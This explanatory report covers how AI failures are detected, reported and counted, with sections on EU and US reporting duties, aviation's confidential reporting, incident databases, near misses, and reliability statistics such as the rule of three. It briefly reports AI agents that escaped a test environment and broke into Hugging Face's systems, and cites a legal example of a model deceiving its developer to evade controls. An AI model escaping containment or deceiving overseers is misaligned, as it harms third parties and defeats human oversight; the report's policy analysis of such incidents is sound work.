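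Detecting failures is hard, even for companies with staff on call around the clock. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of generative-AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. The monitors' true record can only be worse, because the study could not count incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed.

The victim of a failure may also notice it without knowing whose system failed. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the intrusion came from its own agents, which had escaped from a test environment during an internal security evaluation (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

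Evidence can disappear soon after a failure is detected. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, with more than 400 participants, and published its report in November. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, participants pointed out that an AI system may give different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure. The records they need may also belong to a model developer, a cloud provider or a reseller. For example, if a hospital's language model recommends a dangerous dose, the hospital may have the question and the answer, while only the vendor knows which version of the model produced it.

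Participants therefore wanted contracts to cover incident notification, evidence preservation and the right to audit. NIST plans to update its guide to handling security incidents so that it also covers AI malfunctions and misuse that cause harm. Sidhu and colleagues warn, however, that logs of user data threaten privacy, and that attackers can sometimes identify people even in pseudonymised data.

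Information about failures is also lost in reporting. A 2026 paper in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* could specifically identify only seven of 307 recorded AI incidents, or about 2%, in company filings. Companies write these filings for investors and can leave out events too small to affect the business, so the low share doesn't prove concealment. But it does mean a regulator can't use the filings in place of incident reports.

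Few reported incidents get an investigation like the one in Tempe. The NTSB could reconstruct that crash because it had legal powers, specialists and the car's data. US hospitals have no equivalent agency. In September 2026, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a five-member federal board that would investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI. The board would have no regulatory powers, which might make companies more willing to talk to it.

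The last loss is in sharing, since a company can learn exactly what went wrong and tell nobody.

Some failures are more likely to be lost than others. A report of a death on a public road will probably get through every step, but a bad recommendation that a nurse ignores may be lost at the first. Anyone who builds a taxonomy from the remaining records will therefore know more about severe, visible and physical failures than about less noticeable ones.

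### What companies must report

Laws in the European Union and the United States oblige some companies to report. The main duties differ in what triggers them.

| Duty | What triggers a report | Time limit | Does it cover failures without harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | 2, 10 or 15 days | No |
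| US crash reports | A crash with an automated driving or driver-assistance system in use, above certain thresholds | 5 days for serious crashes, monthly for some others | Only if there was a crash |
| US medical device reports | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again | Usually 30 days for manufacturers | Yes, some malfunctions |

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due within 15 days of the provider learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of EU law.

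The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must also investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later search for causes. That rule addresses one of the losses described above, because retraining a faulty model may destroy the best evidence of the fault. Under the European Commission's draft reporting template, providers would also give the software version, for which the two large public databases have no separate field.

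The definition does not cover every serious disruption. In the invented festival outage, the operator restored mobile service after three hours, so on a plain reading the disruption was serious but not irreversible. The outage would still be reportable if the delay seriously harmed the health of the man with chest pain. If he had recovered fully, a regulator might never have heard about the forecasting failure.

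Article 73 also leaves out many critical systems. Cars and aircraft fall under their own EU product laws, so Article 73 does not require a report when a car's pedestrian detector misses someone. For medical devices, it requires reports only of breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, since the device laws already cover injuries. The same limit applies to other high-risk systems whose providers have equivalent reporting duties under EU law. It particularly affects systems that run electricity, gas and water supplies, road traffic and digital networks.

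### Do the EU duties apply yet?

The AI Act was due to apply generally from August 2, 2026. Days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. Those rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems listed by use, such as those in critical infrastructure, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

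Sources disagree about whether the duty to report incidents was also postponed. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* records that Article 73 became applicable on August 2, 2026 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, gives 2027 and 2028 as the dates for the reporting duty.

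The argument for the earlier date is based on the wording of the Omnibus, which postpones three sections of Chapter III of the Act. Article 73 is not in that chapter. *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, also shows the general date unchanged except for provisions with their own dates. In *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the law firm White & Case interprets the delay as limited to Chapter III.

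But the postponed sections include the article that determines which systems are high-risk, so until that article applies, it is unclear who must comply with Article 73. The amended Article 111 also generally exempts operators from the Act if their high-risk system is on the market before the postponed rules begin, unless they significantly change its design after that date. This exemption would cover a water company's control system sold in December 2026.

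On the stronger reading of the text, the reporting duty has formally begun, but few, if any, providers of high-risk systems seem to have to comply before December 2027. Until a court or the Commission settles the matter, regulators can expect few reports, and a low count would be weak evidence of how often these systems fail.

The guidance is also late. The Act required it by August 2, 2025. The Commission published a draft in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025) and took comments until November 7. Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025), but Latvijas Banka still listed the guidance as a draft after the July amendments.

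*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the draft should be changed before it becomes final, because it assumes that an incident involves one system and one event. In the paper's example, false data fed into several connected AI systems could cause cascading power cuts, with no single system obviously at fault. Each provider could then reasonably doubt that its own system was the cause and wait for another to report. The draft also gives users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report.

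### Crash and device reports in the United States

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required crash reports under a standing order since 2021. The order covers automated driving systems and the driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while a person supervises. A crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't leave out a crash because its software handed control back a second before impact.

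An amendment in June 2025 reduced the reporting burden by giving companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes, such as those in which somebody dies or goes to hospital. Companies no longer have to report a crash involving a driver-assistance system just because a vehicle needed towing. They report minor crashes of automated cars monthly if the property damage probably exceeds $1,000.

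The five-day limit may make first reports more accurate. Dropping the towing criterion makes failure counts harder to compare over time, because reports from before and after June 2025 don't cover the same crashes. If reported driver-assistance crashes fall after that month, an analyst has to check how much of the fall comes from the new rule before crediting safer software.

NHTSA warns against using its crash data to compare manufacturers. Some cars transmit crash data automatically, while other manufacturers learn of a crash only if a customer complains or the police contact them, so a company with a better detection system will look more dangerous. Companies may also ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, the description of the crash and whether the car was within its intended operating conditions. An outside researcher may then know that a car hit a parked truck but not which software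 version it was running or whether that software was designed for that road.

Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. They usually have 30 days to report, or five working days when they have to act quickly to prevent a substantial risk to public health. Hospitals have reporting duties too.

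Despite this wider scope, few AI devices appear in the data. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, about 95% of the 691 devices examined had no reported adverse events. Most of those devices may be safe or seldom used. But a radiologist who overlooks a tumour that the software also missed has no reason to suspect the software, and a patient diagnosed a year late will rarely trace the delay to an algorithm. Mechanical faults are much easier to notice, which may be why they dominated the 266 reports on machine-learning devices.

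*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* also found missing data in the reports that do arrive. Missing data is the biggest problem when the reason it is missing is related to the failure. If manufacturers leave the event date blank mainly for problems that developed slowly, an analyst who discards undated reports will lose many cases of models that no longer match their patients.

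### What Cruise left out

The NHTSA order was in force on October 2, 2023, when a driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it started to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres). Engineers hired by Cruise later found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and that it was designed to move out of traffic after a side impact.

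Cruise's first written report to NHTSA described the collision but not the dragging, although staff already knew about it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued the company's permits, said Cruise had also not shown it the video of the dragging at a meeting the next day. Cruise maintained it had played the whole video. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency, asked for the footage and received it on October 13. On October 24, it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars.

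For more than a week, the agency that could take these cars off the road did not know about the dragging, the most important fact about the crash. The omission would also have changed how a coder classified the crash. According to the first report, a human driver had caused it and the robotaxi could not stop in time, so there was little for Cruise to fix. A full report would have shown a separate failure, in which the car did not recognise what it had hit and moved when it should have stayed still. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to correct this behaviour.

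Much later, in September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for its incomplete reports. In November, it admitted to the US Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. These sums were small for a subsidiary of General Motors, and losing its permits hurt Cruise far more.

The case partly supports mandatory reporting, because without the legal duty there would have been no report to find incomplete. It also shows the system's main weakness, which is that regulators depended on the company for the video and discovered the gap because two agencies compared what they knew. If a language model gives bad advice in a hospital, there may be no video and no second agency to compare information with.

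### Confidential reports in aviation

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport near Washington in bad weather. The controller cleared it for the approach, assuming the crew would stay high enough to avoid the terrain, but the crew took this to mean they could descend to 1,800 feet (about 550 metres). The aircraft flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

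About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had an internal reporting programme and warned its own pilots, but the warning, which might have prevented the crash, never reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to run it. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System began operating in April 1976 and has since received more than two million reports.

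A report passes through several hands:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other member of staff describes an unsafe event or condition and gives a name and contact details.
2. At least two analysts with experience in aviation read the report. If it describes an urgent danger, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can remove it.
3. An analyst may phone the reporter to ask what happened and why.
4. NASA returns the slip with the reporter's identity, which serves as proof of filing, and removes identifying details from the record.
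5. The anonymous account goes into a database that anyone can search.

The FAA does not use these reports to punish the people who file them. It also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person filed a report within ten days and has had no violation in the previous five years. Reports of crimes or accidents are not protected, and NASA passes them to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. The system therefore collects reports of near misses and minor mistakes, while the NTSB investigates crashes.

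An AI incident database most obviously lacks step 3. Its editors can look for another article, but they usually can't phone the engineer who was on duty. NASA acknowledges that confidential reports can't be used to calculate how often incidents happen. If reports about one airport double, the danger may have increased, or people may have become more willing to report it.

A similar system for AI would face two further difficulties. First, an aircraft's crew can notice and report that something almost went wrong, but a driverless car may have no one on board to do so. Second, the FAA's promise not to prosecute is valuable to pilots because the FAA is the agency they fear. An engineer at an AI company is more likely to fear an employer or a confidentiality agreement, and a regulator's promise would not help with either.

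The non-profit MITRE launched a confidential site for reporting AI incidents in 2025. According to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, companies can use it to report malicious acts such as model tampering and voice cloning. A company may find it easier to admit that it was attacked than that its own model failed in normal use, so experience with reports of attacks may not carry over to reports of ordinary failures.

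### Public databases

The AI Incident Database instead relies on published reports. Its stated aim is to learn from every failure, as aviation does, on the grounds that without a shared record every product team starts from zero. It held more than 750 incidents in 2024, 1,140 at one point in 2025 and 1,505 in June 2026. The OECD's largely automated tracker added about 330 incident reports a month in 2025.

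These figures do not measure how often AI fails. Paeth and colleagues had over 3,000 third-party reports for their 750 incidents, about four per incident, so a database's total depends on whether it counts events or articles about them. The growth since 2024 could come from more failures, wider use of AI, more press interest or more volunteers submitting articles.

Repeated failures are also hard to count. A translation system that makes the same offensive mistake for 10,000 users could count as one incident or as 10,000. The database's editors proposed recording such repeats as "variants" of a known incident if they share its causes, involve the same system and do similar harm. This keeps the list readable, but an analyst who counts only incidents will give a defect that hurt one person the same weight as one that hurt thousands. The editors also found that reports of several crashes of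 the same car model may lack the technical details needed to tell them apart.

Incident databases that depend on press reports cover critical systems unevenly. Bystanders can film a robotaxi blocking a fire engine, but when a forecasting model causes a grid operator to buy expensive emergency power, the failure may appear only in the operator's accounts. A public database might therefore contain a hundred robotaxi incidents and no forecasting failures, even if both happened equally often.

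Governments could fill part of this gap. The US tracks aviation incidents and device failures but has no central database for AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). The Future Society, a non-profit, has called for one where companies could report incidents and alert the government to new threats. To inform the design of such a system, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. It discusses, among other choices, whether a regulator should run the system, a question that led the FAA to have NASA run its aviation reporting system.

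### Should near misses count?

The EU's definition of a serious incident and the OECD's definition of an AI incident both require actual harm. The AI Incident Database also accepts "near harm", such as when an automated Uber car ran a red light without hitting anyone. Researchers at CSET, the Georgetown centre behind the harm scheme described earlier, argue that mandatory reporting should cover near misses too.

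California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents, including some that have not yet caused harm. One example is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers normally have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York has adopted the same definition of a critical safety incident.

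The argument for including near misses is that the difference between a near miss and an accident is often chance. If Elaine Herzberg had walked slightly faster, Uber would have had nothing to report under a definition based on harm, but the software would have been just as dangerous to the next person. TWA 514 is an even stronger example, because a near miss involving the same misunderstanding came before the crash.

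The main objection to requiring near-miss reports is their volume. In the Kenyan clinics, the harmful recommendations that clinicians seem to have stopped were arguably near misses, and they occurred in about 3% of patient encounters. At that rate, a health service with a million encounters a year would have to file some 33,000 near-miss reports, most of them about cases in which clinicians did their job. Sidhu and colleagues also note that wider reporting duties burden both the companies and the authorities, particularly if someone has to read each report.

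The FDA's experience supports both sides. Of the 266 reports about machine-learning devices, 223 described no harm, so a rule that only collected reports of harm would have excluded 84% of them. It would have excluded the eight harmless use problems, which were needed to compare use problems with device problems. But most of the 223 concerned mechanical trouble, and a regulator looking for AI failures would not have needed many of those.

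Much of the disagreement comes from treating all near misses alike. When a pedestrian jumps out of the way of an automated car, the incident deserves an individual report, because nothing in the system prevented the harm. When a clinician rejects a bad AI recommendation, a safeguard has worked as intended, and a monthly count by type of error would probably be enough. A rise in that count would show that the hospital increasingly depends on its staff to catch mistakes.

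Under EU rules, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Their reports can include individual or aggregate data on near misses connected to the incident, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but these data can only supplement a report that a serious incident has already triggered. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

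Even with agreed rules, somebody has to look for near misses. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for monitoring them in AI, although mature high-risk industries treat such monitoring as a normal part of detecting danger. Automated cars could do much of this monitoring themselves, for instance by saving data whenever they brake hard or pass very close to a person. A water company would first have to decide what counts as a near miss for its forecasting model.

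### Energy and water

In energy and water, information about AI use is limited even before a failure occurs. Companies use AI to forecast demand, predict which equipment needs maintenance, monitor infrastructure and support operating decisions. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure*, a project with the UK AI Security Institute, finds limited visibility of where companies use AI, how much they depend on it and whether they could manage if it failed. The evidence is scattered across sectors, and there is no widely adopted method for assessing how AI affects the resilience of essential services.

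An incident count means little without knowing how many organisations use AI. Suppose a regulator receives no reports of AI failures from 20 water companies in a year. If all 20 use AI to control pumps and would have noticed a failure, the lack of reports is mildly reassuring. If only two use it, the lack of reports is almost no evidence of safety. At present, the regulator may not know which is the case.

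RAND Europe and the Institute are developing a monitoring framework that separates how exposed a sector is to AI, what could make it fragile, and how well companies have prepared. Several of the fragilities they list would not show up in incident reports until it was too late. For example, staff may lose the skill to run a plant by hand, or many companies may come to depend on one vendor. Relying on one vendor creates a risk of common-cause failure, since a faulty update could affect all of its customers on the same day.

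The EU's new definition of a safety component may leave some of these systems outside the reporting duty even after 2027. Under the Omnibus, AI intended solely for purposes such as efficiency or performance does not count as performing a safety function. A provider could present a model that forecasts electricity demand as an efficiency tool. The model would then count as a safety component only if its failure endangered people or property, and the provider and the regulator might not agree on that until after a blackout.

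A regulator does not have to wait for that dispute to be settled. Power and water companies already investigate major outages for their own purposes, and a regulator could use an outage form to ask whether a learned model's output influenced any decision in the hours before the outage, and which version of the model produced it. Many operators would probably have to answer "don't know" at first, but even that would help the regulator find out where AI is in use and which companies keep too few records to explain a failure.

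## How much experience is enough

Even if every operator filled in such a form, the regulator would have to decide when it had enough experience to draw conclusions. It needs many hours or miles of operation to estimate how often a system fails, and many incidents to judge whether its list of failure classes is complete. New kinds of failure can keep turning up in a system whose overall failure rate is well known, as happened with robotaxis in 2026.

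### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour, and its failures are independent of each other. The probability that it runs for *n* hours without a failure is then e^(−λ*n*). To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, one looks for the rate at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

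According to the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* failure-free hours is about 3/*n*. If a pump controller has run for 3,000 hours without failing, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 hours on average.

In civil aviation, the usual target for a critical system is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 340 years. The target is less strict than it looks, because it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

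Littlewood and Strigini also asked how long a clean record is likely to continue. For an observer with no other information, a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing will run for another *t* hours with probability *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000. The observer must see a billion clean hours before there is an even chance of a billion more.

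### Why testing alone falls short

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, Butler and Finelli looked for ways to shorten the test. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that when engineers fix bugs as they appear, frequent faults show up first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves reliability less. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last bug. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

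Engineers might also have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority output. But a test that could rule out common-cause failure would take as long as the test they wanted to avoid. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Two independent versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they really fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would overestimate the system's safety a thousandfold.

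Testing faster than real time can work for systems that act rarely. According to Butler and Finelli's formula, testing a system that receives one input a day would take about 16 months if each input took a tenth of a second to test. A model that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand is one such system, but the testing would need about 400 million realistic days with known demand, and a grid operator with 30 years of records has about 11,000.

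Aircraft makers get past this limit with evidence from outside the tests. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that manufacturers examine the design thoroughly enough to have good reason to believe it contains few or no faults. An engineer who is 95% confident that there are none can expect *n* failure-free hours to continue for about another 10*n*. A manufacturer can also start with a small fleet. If the aircraft in service during the first year need only 100,000 safe hours, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing is enough, and the first year's flying then supports a claim about the second.

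That initial confidence comes from understanding how the system works inside. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is currently infeasible for learned components, so developers of a pedestrian detector cannot count on the factor of ten. Taxonomies built on experience are also limited, because if a class of failure has to stay rarer than once in a billion hours, engineers must design against it before anyone has seen it happen.

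### What 271 million miles can show

Cars have an easier target, because human drivers have fatal crashes far more often than airliners do. In a 2016 report for RAND, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the standard. To show with 95% confidence that they are no worse, automated cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by that rate (*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*). A critique on the website Driverless Future counts fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several people, and gets 291 million miles. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

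Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It was adding more than four million miles a week (Alvarez, 2026, *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*), so it probably passed 275 million in early July.

But those miles included at least one death. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in the Phoenix area, fell into the road and died after another car hit him, as *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports. This death counts even if the Waymo car did nothing wrong, because the human death rate also includes deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 4.7, and the required distance grows to 435 million miles. Two deaths would raise it to about 580 million. Waymo says it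 has too few miles for a statistical comparison of deaths alone.

Showing that robotaxis are safer than people takes even longer than showing that they are no worse. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate that demonstrating a 20% improvement would require five billion miles, although it criticises the statistical method behind the figure. At four million miles a week, driving that far would take 24 years.

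Experience of less severe crashes accumulates much faster. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Chance could have kept Waymo's number low, but three or fewer would be very unlikely if the true average for that distance were above nine. For crashes with any injury, Waymo reports a rate of 0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers.

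The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US car insurers, checked Waymo's record independently. Over roughly 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In Austin, however, the robotaxis crashed 4% more often than people did, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do, but evidence on deaths is still limited.

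### Why counts need a denominator

Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, but the crash rate per million miles has been falling, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Someone who saw only the accident count would conclude that the cars were getting worse. To calculate a rate, an analyst needs the exposure, meaning the number of hours, miles or patients over which a failure could have occurred.

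Medical reports have the same gap. One mammography device accounted for 184 of the 266 reports on machine-learning devices discussed earlier. If hospitals had used it for ten million scans, that would be about 18 reports per million. Another device with three reports from 10,000 scans would have 300 per million. A regulator who ranked the two by number of reports would wrongly investigate the first device before the second, despite its much lower rate.

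The exposure also has to match the failure being measured. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because its cars have driven few freeway miles. On November 11, 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three had entered an active construction closure, and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about such failures. Even freeway miles would be a poor denominator, since a car can fail in a construction zone only when it encounters one. The best measure would be failures per construction zone encountered.

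Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* that any reliability estimate for a learned component should explicitly include its operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use. Koopman adds in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, that safety involves more than the net failure rate because risk can be concentrated in hot spots.

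Two crash rates can also differ because one counts crashes and the other counts crashed vehicles. Waymo gives US averages of 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The second figure is higher because many crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi operator counts its own crashed cars, so the matching average is 3.3. Comparing its rate with 1.9 would make the fleet look about 70% worse than it is.

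### What an update does to old evidence

The rule of three assumes that the system stays the same, but developers keep changing robotaxi software. Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua that this makes it difficult to draw definite conclusions from miles driven by earlier versions. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases. It argues that recent miles make up most of the total, that researchers have long grouped different versions of safety technology together, and that splitting the data would weaken the statistics.

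Suppose a company releases new software every six weeks and its fleet drives four million miles a week. Each version then covers 24 million miles. Even with no deaths, the 95% upper bound on that version's death rate would be 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than 11 times the human rate. Each version would be replaced before its own record could establish that it is as safe as human drivers, so confidence in a new version has to come partly from its similarity to earlier ones.

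Littlewood and Strigini show why a program's similarity to an earlier version is a weak basis for trusting it in a critical system. A repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the system. Engineers can be confident that the repaired program is at least as reliable as the old one only if they are confident that the repair added nothing harmful, and the only way Littlewood and Strigini see to gain that confidence is to run the program for a long time.

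Repairs can also fail to fix the original problem. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026 because their software failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. It gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but the same kind of failure led to the November ban. The regulator noted that the new incidents came after corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

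Some evidence from earlier versions is still useful after an update, though. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect. A developer can report results for the current version next to the pooled total, so readers can see how much of the record comes from software still in use.

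### Is the list of classes complete?

A low failure rate does not show that investigators have seen every way in which a system can fail. For this, analysts can use the Good-Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician Alan Turing:

chance that the next incident belongs to an unseen class ≈ classes seen exactly once ÷ number of incidents

Suppose a regulator has 200 incidents, and 18 classes contain only one incident each. If someone removes one incident at random and compares it with the other 199, it will look new only if it was the sole member of its class. That is true of 18 of the 200 incidents, or 9%. The next incident is in nearly the same position as the one removed, so it has about a 9% chance of being new. Of the next 100 incidents, about nine should fall outside the existing classes, give or take several.

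The estimate does not give the number of missing classes, because the 9% could come from one common class or fifty rare ones. An estimate of zero does not prove that the list is complete, either. By the rule of three, a class that makes up 1.5% of all incidents has a 5% chance of being absent from the first 200.

Finer classes raise the estimate and coarser ones lower it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* sorted 78 serious Waymo crashes, in 48 of which another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. If all 48 form one class, no class has a single member and the estimate for rear-end crashes is zero. The article divides them further by what the Waymo was doing:

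| Situation | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Stopped at a stop sign or traffic light | 24 |
| Moving | 13 |
| Yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle | 6 |
| Picking up or dropping off a passenger | 4 |
| Standing in a line of cars that a fast-moving car hit | 1 |

Now one class has a single member, so the estimate is 1 ÷ 48, or about 2%. If an analyst also split the crashes by weather, street and time of day, almost every crash would be in a class of its own and the estimate would approach 100%. A sensible level of detail is one at which different classes need different countermeasures. The analyst should fix that level before calculating, and should not put unfamiliar incidents into a large "other" class, because that would hide the novelty the estimate is meant to measure.

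The Good-Turing estimate also assumes that incidents are independent draws from an unchanging mix of classes. Real incidents often arrive in bursts, because every car in a fleet runs the same software. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports that Waymo's June recall followed 13 construction-zone incidents in April and May. When a new class arrives in a burst like this, it has only one recorded incident very briefly, so the estimate comes out too low.

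An analyst can correct for this by counting each underlying defect once. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that the June recall was Waymo's sixth. At least three of the six concerned a failure that no other recall covered: flooded roads, stopped school buses and construction zones. The chance that the next recall will involve a new kind of failure would then be at least 3 ÷ 6, or 50%. Six recalls are too few for a reliable figure, but they suggest that the list of classes was still far from complete after hundreds of millions of miles.

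The estimate applies only to the next reported incident, and unreported failures may belong to quite different classes. Retraining can also add new classes, so an estimate based on last year's incidents may not apply to software that has been retrained since.

The estimate's most serious weakness is that it gives every incident the same weight. A class that causes one incident in 10,000 has a 98% chance of being absent from a list of 200 incidents, yet it could cause most of the deaths. A faulty update that disabled the brakes of a whole fleet at once would belong to such a class. Analysts have to look for these failures by asking what could happen, because a count of past incidents will probably not include them.

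### Near misses and simulation

Near misses are more frequent than accidents, so they provide evidence sooner. California based its freeway ban on near misses in construction zones, which Waymo says caused no injuries or collisions. Suppose one in 500 incursions into construction zones injures a worker. After 15 incursions, a regulator knows that the cars have a problem, although the expected number of injuries is only 0.03.

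To forecast injuries from near misses, however, the regulator would need to know that ratio of 1 in 500, which it can learn only from a record of injuries. The ratio also differs between classes. A car that enters a closed lane at low speed may almost never hurt anyone, while one that fails to detect a pedestrian often will. If the regulator counted all near misses together, a fall in a harmless class could hide a rise in a deadly one.

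Automatic recording can also miss failures. If a car saves data only when it brakes hard, it will record nothing when its detector misses a pedestrian who then jumps aside. A detector's most important failures may therefore be the least likely to appear in its own near-miss data. A roadside camera or a second, independent sensor could catch some of them.

Simulation lets developers test dangerous situations without waiting for them to occur. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is useful because Waymo's road mileage is still too small to draw conclusions about deaths. But the sample contains only crashes that happened to human drivers, so it can't be used to estimate how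 often the software would cause a fatal crash that a person would have avoided. Roads & Bridges reported, for example, that some of the cars that entered construction lanes did so because the software gave priority to avoiding other hazards.

Once developers have identified a class of failure, such as errors in construction zones, they can simulate thousands of these zones with different signs, cones and lighting, and test each new release in all of them before it reaches the road. They can count simulated miles as road miles in the rule of three only if the simulator presents each situation as often and as realistically as the road does. For example, if the simulator includes no people under umbrellas, a billion simulated miles without a missed pedestrian provide no evidence that the system will detect them.

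## How classified failures have led to countermeasures

Naming a class of failures, such as construction-zone errors, also lets a regulator compare it with other kinds of failure and decide which to address first.

### What a class adds to a single repair

A repair after one accident removes one cause of it. To choose between measures for a whole sector, a regulator needs an estimate of how much harm each class of failure does and how much of that harm a measure would stop. The total risk is a sum over the classes:

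*R* = Σ *f*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ × *u*ᵢ

For class *i*, *f* is the number of events a year, *s* is the average harm per event, and *u* is the share of events the countermeasure does not prevent. Without a countermeasure, *u* is 1.

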